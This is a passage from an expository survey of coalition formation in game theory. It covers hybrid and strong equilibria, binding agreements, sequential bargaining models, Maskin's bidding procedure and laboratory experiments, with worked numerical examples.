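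If each player is a separate coalition, the hybrid solutions are the Nash equilibria. If all players form the grand coalition, the hybrid solutions are the core, defined on the assumption that players who leave expect the outsiders to choose the actions most harmful to them. In the published version, *The hybrid solutions of an n-person game* (1992), Zhao proved that a hybrid solution exists for a partition if strategy sets are compact and convex, payoffs are continuous, and each player's payoff is quasi-concave in the strategies of that player's coalition. Quasi-concavity is weaker than concavity and requires only that an average of two strategy choices never gives a lower payoff than the worse of the two. Nash's existence theorem and Herbert Scarf's theorem for the core are the two extreme cases of Zhao's result.

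In the public good game, if all three players contribute, nobody can guarantee more than 0 by leaving, because the other two might stop contributing. Full cooperation is therefore a hybrid solution for the grand coalition under that pessimistic core, even though the other two would each lose 0.2 by carrying out this threat. *On the Strong Hybrid Solution of an N-Person Game* proposes a refinement that also rules out joint actions when a coalition could help one member without hurting any other, but it does not address the threat.

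Ichiishi's *A Social Coalitional Equilibrium Existence Lemma* (1981) had already combined Nash equilibrium and the core in a more abstract model, partly to prove that equilibria exist in economies of worker-managed firms. The workers in each firm cooperate with one another, but other firms' decisions also affect them. *Generalization of the social coalitional equilibrium structure* (Urai, Murakami and Chen, 2023) extended Ichiishi's model to players who belong to several coalition structures at once.

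### Letting any group change its actions

So far the partition has been fixed. We can instead let any group of players change their actions together while everyone else's stay the same. A strong Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no group can make all its members better off by such a change. Robert Aumann introduced it in 1959, in *Acceptable Points in General Cooperative n-Person Games*.

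The prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium, because mutual confession is its only Nash equilibrium and both suspects would gain by switching to silence together. Aumann was mainly interested in repeated play. His *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (1960) describes the central result of the 1959 paper as a link between "acceptable" payoffs in a single play and average payoffs at strong equilibria of the repeated game. In an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, both suspects can stay silent until one confesses, and confess from then on. If they care about their long-run average payoffs, neither gains by confessing, and no joint plan gives both more than 3.

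Moreno and Wooders (1996) explain that strong equilibrium is too strict for a single play because it requires an agreement to survive every deviation, including those that would not themselves be stable. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, require an agreement to survive only self-enforcing deviations. A group's deviation is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it can gain from a further self-enforcing deviation. The definition starts with single players, who contain no smaller group, and builds up to larger groups.

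Mutual confession is coalition-proof. If both suspects switched to silence, either could then get 4 instead of 3 by confessing, so their joint deviation doesn't count. The public good game also has no strong equilibrium, because when nobody contributes, two players could each gain 0.2 by contributing together. But either of them could then get 0.6 by stopping, so contributing nothing is coalition-proof. With two players, a Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof exactly when no other Nash equilibrium is better for both.

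Greenberg's (1989) *Deriving strong and coalition-proof nash equilibria from an abstract system* obtains both concepts from a single system of outcomes and objections. The strong equilibria are the system's core, the outcomes nobody can object to. The coalition-proof equilibria come from its stable set, a concept due to von Neumann and Morgenstern. A set of outcomes is stable if no objection leads from one outcome in the set to another, and every outcome outside the set faces an objection that leads into it.

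Another way to weaken strong equilibrium is to limit which coalitions can deviate. Laraki (2009), in *Coalitional Equilibria of Strategic Games*, starts from a list of permissible coalitions, which may overlap. If the list contains only single players, we get Nash equilibrium, and if it contains every coalition, we get strong equilibrium. Laraki calls the general case a coalitional equilibrium, which is different from the concept of the same name above. If the list contains the grand coalition and single players, for example, mutual silence in the prisoner's dilemma is still not an equilibrium, because each suspect can gain by deviating alone. *On existence of equilibrium under social coalition structures* uses similar restrictions to represent limits on communication and coordination.

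### Equilibrium binding agreements

Strong and coalition-proof equilibrium both assume that when a coalition deviates, outsiders keep their actions unchanged. That makes sense when nobody can make a binding agreement. But when the suspects can sign a contract to stay silent, deviating means refusing to sign, and a suspect who refuses cannot expect the other to stay silent.

Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, therefore ask what would happen after negotiations broke down. They imagine all the players in one room, from which groups may walk out for good into rooms of their own. Players in the same room can make binding agreements with each other but not with players elsewhere. The solution comes from a recursion that starts with the finest partition:

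1. If everyone is alone, the binding agreements are the Nash equilibria.
2. For a coarser partition, consider only actions from which no coalition can make all its members better off, given what the other coalitions do.
3. Discard any of these actions if a group can leave its coalition and bring about a binding agreement, in a finer partition, that all its members prefer.
4. Continue until we reach the grand coalition. If it has no binding agreement, the prediction is the coarsest partition, or partitions, that does.

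Sometimes a group gains by leaving only if other groups also leave, and those groups need their own reason to do so. If any of them stayed, the resulting partition must have no binding agreement, and one of those that stayed must then want to leave.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a suspect who leaves the coalition gets 1. This rules out the outcomes that leave one suspect with 0, but not mutual silence. If the suspects can pay each other, they may divide their total payoff of 6 in any way that gives each at least 1, and these divisions are exactly the core. The recursion supplies the rule about leaving that the simple fixed-partition model lacked. Ray and Vohra note that their solution also coincides with the core in larger games if outsiders' actions don't affect a coalition's payoffs.

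In the public good example, suppose player 1 leaves the grand coalition. Players 2 and 3 get 0.2 each if they keep contributing and 0 if they separate, so they stay together, and player 1 gets 1.2. Any player could get 1.2 by leaving, so keeping all three would require a total of 3.6. Full cooperation produces only 2.4, so the grand coalition has no binding agreement. The predicted outcome is that two players contribute as a pair and the third free-rides.

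Adding a fourth player restores full cooperation. If all four contribute, each gets 4 × 0.6 − 1 = 1.4. If one player left, one of the other three would leave as well, so only two would contribute and the first leaver would get 1.2, not the 1.8 available if all three kept contributing. Splitting into two pairs gives everyone 1.4 again, so no group gains by leaving.

The pattern continues for larger groups. A player who leaves saves the cost of 1 but loses 0.6 for each contribution that stops. The leaver gains 0.4 if only their own contribution stops, but loses 0.2 if a second one stops too. With an odd number of players, one can leave and the remaining even number will keep cooperating, but with an even number, any departure leads another player to leave. Full cooperation is therefore a binding agreement exactly when the number of players is even.

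Ray and Vohra found a less regular pattern in an economy where each extra unit of the public good is worth less than the one before. Full cooperation survives there only at some population sizes, which are generally sparse. At other sizes, one coalition produces the good and the remaining players free-ride. The reason is again that the grand coalition survives when the smaller arrangements that could replace it are unstable.

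Full cartels also alternate between holding and failing as the number of firms grows. A full cartel of three firms holds, for the same reason as in the recursive core, but one of five fails. The five-firm cartel earns 36, or 7.2 per firm if shared equally. If one firm leaves and the other four split into two pairs, each of the three coalitions earns 9, so the leaver gains and the paired firms average 4.5 each. The four would not stay together, because they would average only 4. The pairs hold, because a firm that left its partner would cause the other pair to break up too, and five separate firms earn 4 each. Since each firm could earn 9 by leaving, the full cartel would need 45 to satisfy all five. Ray and Vohra computed the outcome for up to nine firms and found that full collusion fails with five, six, seven or eight, but is possible again with nine.

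They also proved that, with three or more players who have at least three strategies each, there are games in which no binding agreement is efficient, and that this remains true if all the payoffs change slightly. In the three-player game behind the proof, everyone gets 2.6 at the Nash equilibrium. If two players form a pair, they get 2.7 each and the outsider gets 3.7. No joint action of all three gives everyone 3.7, so someone always leaves, even though some joint action would have made all three better off than they end up.

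One weakness of the solution is that it lets a departing group be optimistic and count on the binding agreement it likes best. Suppose a two-player game has Nash equilibria with payoffs (5, 1) and (1, 5), and the best joint plans give (6, 2) and (2, 6). Each player expects 5 from breaking off negotiations, but no plan gives both players at least 5, so they never agree. Ray and Vohra do not regard this as a serious example of inefficiency, and their theorem uses games in which a leaver can expect only one outcome.

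### Allowing leavers to join outsiders

Coalitions in this model can split but not merge, so a group that leaves cannot recruit members of another coalition or return to its old one. This restriction makes the recursion possible, because every departure leads to a finer partition that we have already solved. If coalitions could also merge, a move could lead to a coarser partition that we have not yet solved.

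The restriction can change which outcomes are stable even without externalities. In Maschler's game, any pair earns 8 and all three players together earn 9. Under the restriction, a pair is stable however its members divide the 8, as long as each gets at least 0, because the third player can no longer offer one of them a better deal.

In the three-player public good game, the players end up with 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2. With side payments, they could return to full cooperation and all do better, taking, say, 1.4, 0.5 and 0.5. Ray and Vohra call the neglect of such renegotiation a serious issue, but point out that the new agreement may not last, because a player with 0.5 could then leave in the hope of getting 1.2. In Mehmet Ismail's game trees, by contrast, players can regroup after a deviation.

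Effrosyni Diamantoudi and Licun Xue tried to lift the restriction in 2007. According to Ray and Vohra's survey, Diamantoudi and Xue worked with games in which the partition alone determines each player's payoff. Any group may form, including one with members from several coalitions. The players it leaves behind initially stay together and the other coalitions do not change, but further moves may follow. A group is willing to move if its members prefer the partition where the chain of moves will end. The solution is a von Neumann–Morgenstern stable set of partitions.

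In the public good game with equal sharing, player 2 can leave the pair in {1}, {2,3}. Nobody then contributes, and all three players agree to cooperate. Player 2 gives up 0.2 temporarily to end with 0.8. The same final step works if everyone starts alone, so full cooperation forms a stable set by itself. The structure {1}, {2,3} also forms a stable set by itself. Player 1 can reach it directly from full cooperation by leaving. If player 2 or player 3 is the free-rider instead, player 1 can break up the existing pair and wait for players 2 and 3 to form one.

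Allowing players to regroup therefore makes full cooperation possible here but does not guarantee it. In general, the extended solution may not exist, and when it does, it may be inefficient. However, Diamantoudi and Xue obtained a positive efficiency result that covers Cournot markets, where the original solution often predicts that the full cartel will break up.

### Which partition functions come from a strategic game?

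Every strategic game with unique equilibrium payoffs for each partition yields a partition function. Chan (2024), in *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts*, studies the converse question of whether, for a given partition function, there is a strategic game that produces it.

In Chan's construction, each player names a coalition that they belong to. If the named coalitions form a partition, each coalition gets its worth, divided equally among its members. Otherwise, players whose coalition failed to form are penalized, and the others get a bonus. For two players who earn 0 apart and an amount *a* together, the game is as follows.

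| | Player 2 names {2} | Player 2 names {1,2} |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 names {1}** | 0, 0 | θ + 1, −2θ |
| **Player 1 names {1,2}** | −2θ, θ + 1 | a/2, a/2 |

If θ is large enough, each player acting alone does best by naming only themselves, whatever the other does, but a coalition of both does best if both name {1,2}. With a = 4 and θ = 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both players get 0 if they name only themselves and 2 if they both name {1,2}. If only one names {1,2}, that player gets −4 and the other gets 3. With n players, each can name 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions, so three players have 64 combinations of choices.

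Contrary to Chan's claim, this does not work for every strictly superadditive partition function, meaning one in which two coalitions in the same partition always gain in total by merging. In Hafalir's example, three players earn 12 in total when separate and only 10 in the grand coalition. If we raise a pair's worth from 8 to 8.5, every merger strictly increases the merging players' total, so the partition function meets Chan's condition. But no strategic game can produce it, because the grand coalition could always choose the actions that the separate players choose and earn 12.

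The proof requires a coalition to earn more than its parts combined, even when it splits into three or more, and superadditivity alone does not guarantee this. Chan imposes this requirement in the three-player construction, where the grand coalition must earn more than the three players earn in total when separate. The proof works if the requirement is extended to every coalition. The requirement holds automatically if mergers never hurt outsiders, and in particular if there are no externalities.

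Chan also gives two versions for games in which some mergers bring no gain. The same construction still works under Nash equilibrium if the game has no externalities. For games with externalities, Chan uses trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, a stricter form of Nash equilibrium that must survive small mistakes by the players, and the same correction applies.

Superadditivity is not necessary either. Chan calls its weak form a minimal property to expect, since merged players can go on acting as they did before, but outsiders may react. In the three-firm market, two firms would gain from merging if the third kept its output fixed. The third firm expands instead, so the merger lowers their combined profit, yet this partition function comes from a strategic game. In every such game, no partition earns more in total than the grand coalition. The cartel meets this condition but not the stronger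 one in the corrected theorem, so the exact condition lies somewhere between the two.

The derivation also depends on what the players compete over. Suppose the three firms set prices instead of outputs, with unit costs of 0, 1 and 2 and demand as before. Only the coalition containing the lowest-cost firm earns anything, and it sets its price equal to its rivals' lowest cost. Firm 1 alone earns 11, firms 1 and 2 earn 20, firms 1 and 3 earn 11, and all three earn 36. Chan points out that there are no externalities here, because the rivals' lowest cost is the same however they are grouped. The Shapley value is about 20.8 for firm 1, 9.8 for firm 2 and 5.3 for firm 3, and it lies in the core. If we instead value each coalition at what it can guarantee against hostile rivals, every coalition except the full cartel is worth 0, and the Shapley value is 12 for each firm regardless of its costs.

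## Bargaining procedures that produce a partition

Chan's model gives price-setting firms a worth in every partition but does not determine which partition forms. One way to find out is to look for the equilibria of the negotiation itself, as Nash proposed. Economists call this approach the Nash programme, after a 1953 article in which Nash applied it to two bargainers. Each names a demand, and both get what they asked for if the demands are jointly feasible. Many pairs of demands are equilibria. If the players are slightly unsure what is feasible, however, the only equilibria left are demands close to the division that maximises the product of the players' gains from agreeing. Nash had already derived the same division from a list of conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet.

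In a 2020 survey, Serrano lists the core, the Shapley value, the nucleolus and several other cooperative solutions for which theorists have found a negotiation game. The notable exception is von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable set.

These results only partly unite cooperative and non-cooperative game theory. Each solution has its own procedure, so we learn which negotiation rules would lead to, say, the Shapley value, but not whether people negotiating freely would reach it. In Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell's procedure for the Shapley value, every proposal must go to all the players still present, and a proposer whose offer fails may have to drop out. Ray and Vohra object in their survey that nobody has tied such rules to any observed kind of bargaining, and that the rules prevent players from choosing their partners. Most of these procedures also take the worths of coalitions as given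 and assume that accepted proposals are binding. The negotiation is then a second game, added to the one that produced the worths, and it does not yield the Nash equilibria of the first game as a special case.

If players can choose their partners, a negotiation can end in several coalitions.

### Naming coalitions simultaneously

The simplest procedure has a single round. In *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions* (Hart and Kurz, 1983), every player simultaneously names a coalition they want to belong to, and a coalition forms if all its members name it. Hart and Kurz considered two rules for what happens when one member names a different coalition. Either the other members all end up alone, or those who named the same coalition stay together without the one who refused.

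In the three-firm cartel with equal sharing, this choice determines whether the full cartel is stable. Each firm gets 12 in the full cartel. If a refusal dissolves the group (the singletons rule), a firm that refuses gets 9, so no firm refuses. Two firms that left together would get 8 each, so the full cartel is a strong Nash equilibrium. If the group survives a refusal (the stay-together rule), a firm that refuses gets 16, and no partition is stable, just as when nobody reacted to a firm's departure. Both rules are now part of the game, whereas earlier they described players' expectations.

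Testing for deviations by groups is essential here because no player can form a coalition alone, so everyone naming only themselves is always a Nash equilibrium.

Hart and Kurz measured the players' payoffs by the Owen value, which treats coalitions as blocs inside an agreement that includes everyone. De Clippel and Serrano (2008) point out in *Bargaining, Coalitions and Externalities* that the outcome is then efficient whichever blocs form. It may be inefficient when coalitions act separately, as in the cartel.

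Another problem is that the abandoned players cannot react, because they have already named their coalition and cannot name another. In the public-goods game where full cooperation gives everyone 12, the dissolution rule, like the singletons rule, makes full cooperation stable only by separating two players who would rather stay together.

### Proposing coalitions in turn

Bloch (1996), in *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, lets the remaining players react:

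1. The first player in a fixed order proposes a coalition that includes them.
2. The other members reply in turn. The first to refuse makes the next proposal.
3. If all accept, the coalition forms for good and its members leave the negotiation. The first of the remaining players then makes a proposal.

A fixed rule, such as equal division, determines what each player gets in every final partition, so the players negotiate only about who joins whom. Bloch looks for stationary perfect equilibria. "Perfect" means that each player's strategy is a best reply from every point in the negotiation onwards, and "stationary" means that it depends only on the coalitions already formed and the current proposal.

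In the cartel with six firms and equal sharing, each of k coalitions earns (12/(k + 1))², as before. Since the firms are identical, a proposing firm in effect chooses the size of its coalition, and we can work backwards.

If two firms have already chosen to stay alone, the other four would get 9/4 = 2.25 each as a cartel and 144/49, or about 2.9, each if they also stayed separate, so they separate. If only one firm has stayed alone, the next firm can expect about 2.9 from doing the same. It would get 16/5 = 3.2 in a cartel of the remaining five, so it proposes that cartel, and the others accept because a firm that refused would be in the same position as the proposer. The five would earn more in total as a trio and a pair, 18 instead of 16, but once the trio had committed, the last two firms would separate.

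The first firm can therefore expect the following.

| Size of the first coalition | What the other firms do | Payoff per member of the first coalition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Form a cartel of five | 16 |
| 2 | Form a cartel of four, or separate (they are indifferent) | 8 or 2 |
| 3 | Separate | 1.9 |
| 4 | Separate | 2.25 |
| 5 | The last firm is alone | 3.2 |
| 6 | None are left | 6 |

The first firm stays out and the other five form a cartel. All six firms together earn 32, although a full cartel would earn 36. With three or four firms, the full cartel forms because a firm that stayed out could not rely on the others to stay together.

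In a larger market, several firms may stay out one after another before the rest form a cartel. With j firms outside, a cartel of the other n − j is worth forming if its members get at least as much as they would if all n firms were separate:

(12/(j + 2))² / (n − j) ≥ (12/(n + 1))².

Firms keep staying out as long as the remaining firms would still form a cartel without them. With 12 firms, two stay out and ten form the cartel.

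This outcome depends on the rule that a coalition can never grow. Porteiro, Pérez-Castrillo and Macho-Stadler, in *Sequential Formation of Coalitions through Bilateral Agreements*, study the same kind of market but have coalitions form through agreements between two parties at a time. Every subgame perfect equilibrium then ends in the full cartel if there are enough firms and they are patient enough.

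Bloch's game does not always have a stationary equilibrium. In the three-player cycle, player 1 prefers player 2 as a partner, player 2 prefers player 3 and player 3 prefers player 1. Suppose player 2 would accept an offer from player 1. Then player 2 must expect player 3 to refuse, so player 3 must expect player 1 to accept, but player 1 would accept only if player 2 would refuse. The opposite assumption leads to a contradiction in the same way. Bloch shows that a stationary equilibrium exists if every group of remaining players has a core-stable partition, which this cycle lacks. In symmetric games, the coalition sizes are the same in every symmetric stationary equilibrium, apart from coincidental ties.

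### Bargaining over the shares too

Fixed shares leave out half of the problem, since what a player will accept usually depends on who else might take them. The models that let players bargain over both start from Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 game, in which two players divide 1. One proposes a division. If the other refuses, some time passes and the other proposes. Waiting multiplies later payoffs by a discount factor δ, slightly below 1. A responder accepts a share m that equals what they would get by refusing and then proposing:

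m = δ(1 − m), so m = δ/(1 + δ).

As the players become more patient, δ approaches 1 and the division approaches one half each.

Kalyan Chatterjee and colleagues extended this game to coalitions in 1993 and kept the rule that whoever refuses an offer proposes next. In 1996 Akira Okada instead drew each new proposer at random. The two rules lead to different results for very patient players in Maschler's game, in which any pair earns 8 and all three players together earn 9. If the refuser proposes next, a responder can insist on nearly what the proposer gets, so members share equally and, as before, a pair forms.

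With random proposers a pair also forms, but the shares differ. Before the draw, each player expects a third of 8, or 2.67, so a responder accepts an offer of that amount. The proposer keeps 5.33, but would keep only 9 − 5.33 = 3.67 if both other players were included. Responders are weaker here because a player who refuses may be left out of the next proposal. Both rules support Maschler's prediction of a pair at lunch, but the equal split occurs only under the other rule.

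Ray and Vohra show that efficiency requires a strong condition in games without externalities. When a player who refuses a proposal has some chance of proposing next, the grand coalition forms immediately, whoever starts and however patient the players are, only if no coalition has a higher worth per member. A non-empty core does not guarantee this condition. For example, suppose players 1 and 2 earn 10 together, all three players earn 14, and no other coalition earns anything. The payoffs (5, 5, 4) are in the core, but the pair earns 5 per member and the grand coalition only 4.67, so immediate agreement among all three is not assured.

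Inefficiency arises in such games because a proposer has to pay the partners and so does not simply want the largest total. Externalities can cause inefficiency even when the proposer does not have to pay partners. In another example from Ray and Vohra, six players form coalitions in turn, and each coalition's ringleader keeps everything the coalition earns.

| Sizes of the coalitions | What they earn | Total |
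|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 8 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2, 5, 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 0.5, 0.5 | 7 |
| Any others | 0 | 0 |

If the first ringleader forms a trio, the next will form a pair, which earns 5, rather than a second trio, which earns 4. The first trio is then worth only 2. The first ringleader therefore does better by starting with a pair, which will earn 3, and the players end up with the lowest of the three totals.

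With externalities, a coalition's worth is not known until every player has joined a coalition. *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures* (Ray and Vohra, 1999) therefore has each proposal specify a division for every partition that might still result. It proves that a stationary equilibrium always exists if proposers may randomise over which coalition to approach. When players are identical, patient and never make offers that they expect others to refuse, coalition sizes follow from the backward calculation used for the six firms. Each proposer chooses the size with the highest payoff per member, given the coalitions that will form afterwards, and members share almost equally. The equal division that Bloch assumed therefore results from bargaining in symmetric games, and the six-firm market again produces one outsider and a cartel of five.

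If strategies need not be stationary, so that players can condition their behaviour on the whole history, many other outcomes are equilibria when there are three or more players, even in games without externalities.

### When players agree immediately

Letting the player who refuses an offer propose next can delay agreement, because the proposer has the stronger position. Montero (2021), in *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities*, shows that players agree immediately when proposers are chosen at random, provided that coalitions of two or more players always earn something and merging any number of coalitions never lowers their combined worth. The players' expected payoffs cannot add up to more than the grand coalition earns, and waiting reduces them. A proposer can therefore offer everyone slightly more than they would get by waiting and still gain from immediate agreement.

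Immediate agreement can still be inefficient, as Maschler's game shows. If some mergers are unprofitable, players may also stall. In one of Montero's examples, five players can split into a trio that earns 9 and a pair that earns 8. If they form two pairs and a single player, each of these coalitions earns 4. If four players form a group, it earns 9 and the fifth player earns nothing. All other partitions earn nothing. Belonging to the pair that earns 8 is best, at 4 per member, but a pair that forms first will earn only 4 in total. In one equilibrium, players 4 and 5 therefore stall by making unacceptable offers until players 1, 2 and 3 have formed the trio.

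Montero also shows that if the grand coalition always forms immediately, however patient the players are, their expected payoffs must lie in the core of a game in which each coalition receives what it would earn after the other players react in equilibrium. The bargaining game thus determines how a coalition expects outsiders to react, which definitions of the core otherwise have to assume.

For example, suppose all three players earn 9 together, players 2 and 3 earn 5 as a pair, and either of them alone earns nothing. If player 1 leaves, the other two will pair up. If player 1 earns 4 when they pair up, a patient player 1 stays out, because player 1 expects only 3, a third of the 9, from the grand coalition. If player 1 earns 4 only when the other two separate, and nothing otherwise, player 1 would get nothing by leaving, so the grand coalition can form.

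Neither rule for choosing the next proposer is always more efficient. Suppose that among five players a group of four earns 18, a trio earns 14 and other coalitions earn nothing. If the refuser proposes next, a trio forms because it has the highest worth per member, 4.67 against 4.5 for a group of four. If proposers are chosen at random, players fear being excluded, so each accepts about 3.6, and the proposer recruits three of them and keeps 7.2. The total is higher, 18 instead of 14, but the division is very unequal. If a pair can also earn 5 and all five players together can earn 19, the ranking reverses. The refuser-proposes rule leads to a trio and then a pair, which earn 19 in total, while random proposers still form a group of four and earn 18.

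Bargaining with randomly chosen proposers can also have more than one equilibrium partition. Suppose there are five patient players, and coalitions of two, three, four and five earn 4, 9, 11.5 and 13. In one equilibrium, everyone expects a trio followed by a pair, so each player expects 2.6. A proposer then stops at three members, because a fourth would add only 2.5 and would have to be offered 2.6. In the other equilibrium, everyone expects a group of four, so each player expects only 2.3 and adding the fourth member is worthwhile.

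### Maskin's public-good game

Maskin (2016), in *How Can Cooperative Game Theory Be Made More Relevant to Economics?*, uses another procedure, in which players arrive one at a time and those already present compete to recruit each newcomer. The example is the game with three free-riders that de Clippel and Serrano also used. The pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} earn 12, 13 and 14, all three players together earn 24, and a player left out of a pair gets 9.

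Let the players arrive in the order 1, 2, 3. When player 2 arrives, player 1 can offer to form a coalition. To find out what player 2 would accept, we first ask what happens after a refusal:

1. Players 1 and 2 compete for player 3. With player 3, player 1 would earn 13, but losing the competition is worth 9 because player 1 could then free-ride. Player 1 therefore bids up to 13 − 9 = 4.
2. Player 2 bids up to 14 − 9 = 5, and so wins by paying 4.
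3. Player 3 accepts, since there is no pair to free-ride on. Player 2 keeps 14 − 4 = 10.

Player 1 must therefore pay player 2 at least 10 to join. Player 3 would then demand 9, the payoff from free-riding on players 1 and 2. Player 1 would keep 24 − 10 − 9 = 5 in the grand coalition, or 12 − 10 = 2 by stopping with player 2, but gets 9 as a free-rider by making no offer. The outcome is {2,3}, {1}, with payoffs of 9, 10 and 4 and a total of 23.

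Maskin notes that two coalitions also form in the other five arrival orders. The same calculation gives the details. Swapping the first two players makes no difference.

| Last to arrive | Highest bids for that player | Partition | Payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 3 | 4 from player 1, 5 from player 2 | {2,3}, {1} | 9, 10, 4 | 23 |
| Player 2 | 3 from player 1, 5 from player 3 | {2,3}, {1} | 9, 3, 11 | 23 |
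| Player 1 | 3 from player 2, 4 from player 3 | {1,3}, {2} | 3, 9, 10 | 22 |

The players could do better in every case. In the first row, for instance, each could gain a third by splitting the extra 1 that the grand coalition earns. The procedure prevents this because player 1 has to secure agreement from one player at a time, and the payoffs they require assume incompatible alternatives. Player 2's required payoff of 10 assumes that player 3 would accept 4, while player 3's required payoff of 9 assumes that players 1 and 2 are already together. Letting the players renegotiate after {2,3} had formed might recover the lost 1.

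Maskin argues that cooperative theory has had little influence on economics because it either ignores externalities or assumes that the grand coalition forms. He calls finding an approach that properly handles several coalitions "perhaps the most important open problem in cooperative theory". His statement that the theory currently does not allow for a two-coalition outcome is too strong, because the recursive core can select a partition with several coalitions, and the bargaining models of Bloch and of Ray and Vohra had produced such partitions two decades earlier. His criticism applies better to extensions of the Shapley value, most of which divide the grand coalition's worth by definition. The theory still lacks a prediction that does not depend on the details of the bargaining procedure.

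Maskin introduced the bidding procedure in a 2003 address to the Econometric Society, with two main results. The grand coalition forms if no externality is positive, but may not form otherwise. If there are no externalities, a player's average payoff over all arrival orders is the Shapley value. The second result gave the procedure some credibility, because the Shapley value is a classic solution for games without externalities.

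Both proofs are for three players, and de Clippel and Serrano show that neither result extends to four. Their first counterexample has no externalities and is superadditive. The players arrive in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and earn nothing alone. Players 2 and 3 earn 100 together, players 1 and 4 earn 10, and all four earn 120. In equilibrium these two pairs form and earn only 110 in total. To bring everyone together, player 1 would have to pay player 2 the 100 available from pairing with player 3. Players 3 and 4 earn 30 together and player 4 would join player 3 for 1, so player 3 would then demand 29. The two payments would total 129, more than the 120 that all four earn.

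In the second counterexample, the grand coalition earns 10 and forms in every order, but the average payoffs are about (3, 2.67, 2.33, 2) while the Shapley value is (3.25, 2.58, 2.25, 1.92). The Shapley value gives player 1 more because player 1 can earn 1 with any single partner, but these small worths never affect the bidding.

De Clippel and Serrano nevertheless argue that externalities can cause inefficiency, using the model described earlier, in which players first choose their coalitions and then apply a value inside each one. In this model, inefficiency can also arise without externalities. Suppose three players earn 18 together, the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} earn 16, 14 and 12, and a player alone earns nothing. The Shapley value gives the players 7, 6 and 5 in the grand coalition, but players 1 and 2 would get 8 each as a pair. Both prefer this pair to any alternative, so it forms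 and 2 units are lost. Games without externalities avoid such losses if the worths are strictly convex, meaning that a player always adds more to a larger coalition.

### Demands that fall until a group can secure them

*Infra-Bayesian haggling* replaces proposals with learning. Artificial agents play the same game repeatedly, each starting with a finite list of hypotheses about how the others behave. An agent acts on the most rewarding hypothesis that its experience has not yet refuted, so its demands gradually fall as the others' actions rule hypotheses out. The approach is "infra-Bayesian" because a hypothesis may leave part of the others' behaviour open, and the agent then values it by the worst case it allows. The proved results concern a single agent. If the others' behaviour fits one of its hypotheses, and the agent can always return to the situation where that hypothesis starts, then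 its payoff approaches at least what the hypothesis guarantees as the agent becomes more patient. The claims about several such agents playing together are conjectures. With two, the expected outcome is either close to one that they could not both improve on, or one in which an agent falls back on the strategy that guarantees it the most against any opponent. With more than two, a coalition should form as soon as its members can guarantee their current demands whatever outsiders do, and the remaining agents then adapt to it. Aumann's core uses the same cautious standard, which need not lead to an efficient outcome. A review by the researcher who guided the work calls the convergence argument informal and acknowledges that nobody has yet stated it as a rigorous conjecture.

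## Experiments on which coalitions people form

Bargaining models predict different coalitions under different rules, and experimenters can test these predictions directly because they set both the rules and the worth of every coalition. Such tests go back to at least 1954, when Kalisch, Milnor, Nash and Nering asked groups to talk freely, form coalitions and split the proceeds. The players' personalities and their seating around the table affected the results. Later experimenters mostly use computers and strict procedures, and examine how often the grand coalition forms and whether the payoffs match any solution.

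### Handing power to an agent

Nash (2008), in *The Agencies Method for Modeling Coalitions and Cooperation in Games*, modelled cooperation as one player accepting another as an agent who then acts for both. With three players, two acceptances unite all the players in one coalition, and the final agent decides how to divide the total. Nagel, Nash and colleagues, in *The Agencies Method for Coalition Formation in Experimental Games* (2012), had groups of three people play such games for a limited number of rounds. Accepting an agent is risky because the agent may keep most of the money, though the other players may then refuse to accept that agent in the next round. Efficient outcomes depended on people's willingness to accept an agent despite the risk.

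The ten games were all superadditive, and half had a non-empty core. Shinoda and Funaki (2019), in *Unstructured Bargaining Experiment on Three-person Cooperative Games*, used the same ten games but let players propose any coalition and any division at any time. The grand coalition rarely formed, although it formed more often when players had a chat window. Superadditivity is therefore a poor predictor of which coalitions people form, even when they are free to propose the grand coalition.

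Shinoda and Funaki (2025), in *The Core and the Equal Division Core*, tested whether the existence of a core affects which coalition forms. They report that bargainers ignore the weakest coalition, whereas the definition of the core allows any coalition to block.

### Two procedures meant to produce the Shapley value

In *An experiment on the Nash program* (2022), Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues compared two procedures that, in theory, always lead to the grand coalition and give players their Shapley values on average. The 176 subjects, all students at Osaka University, played each of four four-player games twice, with new groups and roles every round.

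- **Offers in turn** (Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, 80 students). A randomly chosen player proposes a division to everyone still present. If anyone refuses, the proposer drops out with what they can earn alone, and someone else proposes.
- **Demands in turn** (Eyal Winter's procedure, 96 students). A randomly chosen player states the payoff they want for joining a coalition, then picks who speaks next. Once a coalition can afford its members' demands, the player who has just spoken can close it, and its members leave with what they asked for.

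In game 1, the players earn 0, 5, 5 and 10 alone, pairs earn 20 or 25, trios earn 50 or 60, and all four earn 100. In game 2, player 1 adds nothing to any coalition, and players 2, 3 and 4 together can earn the full 100. In game 3, each coalition earns the sum of what it earns in games 1 and 2. In game 4, each coalition earns twice what it earns in game 1.

| Game | Procedure | All four | {2,3,4}, {1} | Another trio | Anything else |
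|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers | 63% | 8% | 25% | 5% |
| 1 | Demands | 48% | 4% | 38% | 10% |
| 2 | Offers | 45% | 18% | 5% | 33% |
| 2 | Demands | 0% | 56% | 0% | 44% |
| 3 | Offers | 48% | 13% | 18% | 23% |
| 3 | Demands | 13% | 56% | 15% | 17% |
| 4 | Offers | 75% | 3% | 10% | 13% |
| 4 | Demands | 44% | 8% | 38% | 10% |

If we count {2,3,4} as full cooperation in game 2, players cooperated fully in 62% of rounds with offers and 40% with demands. The main problem with demands was that players were impatient. In 54 of 144 rounds of games 1, 3 and 4, the first player to speak had left in a smaller coalition before the fourth player spoke.

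When the grand coalition did form in game 1, average payoffs were as follows.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 22.1 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 30.4 |
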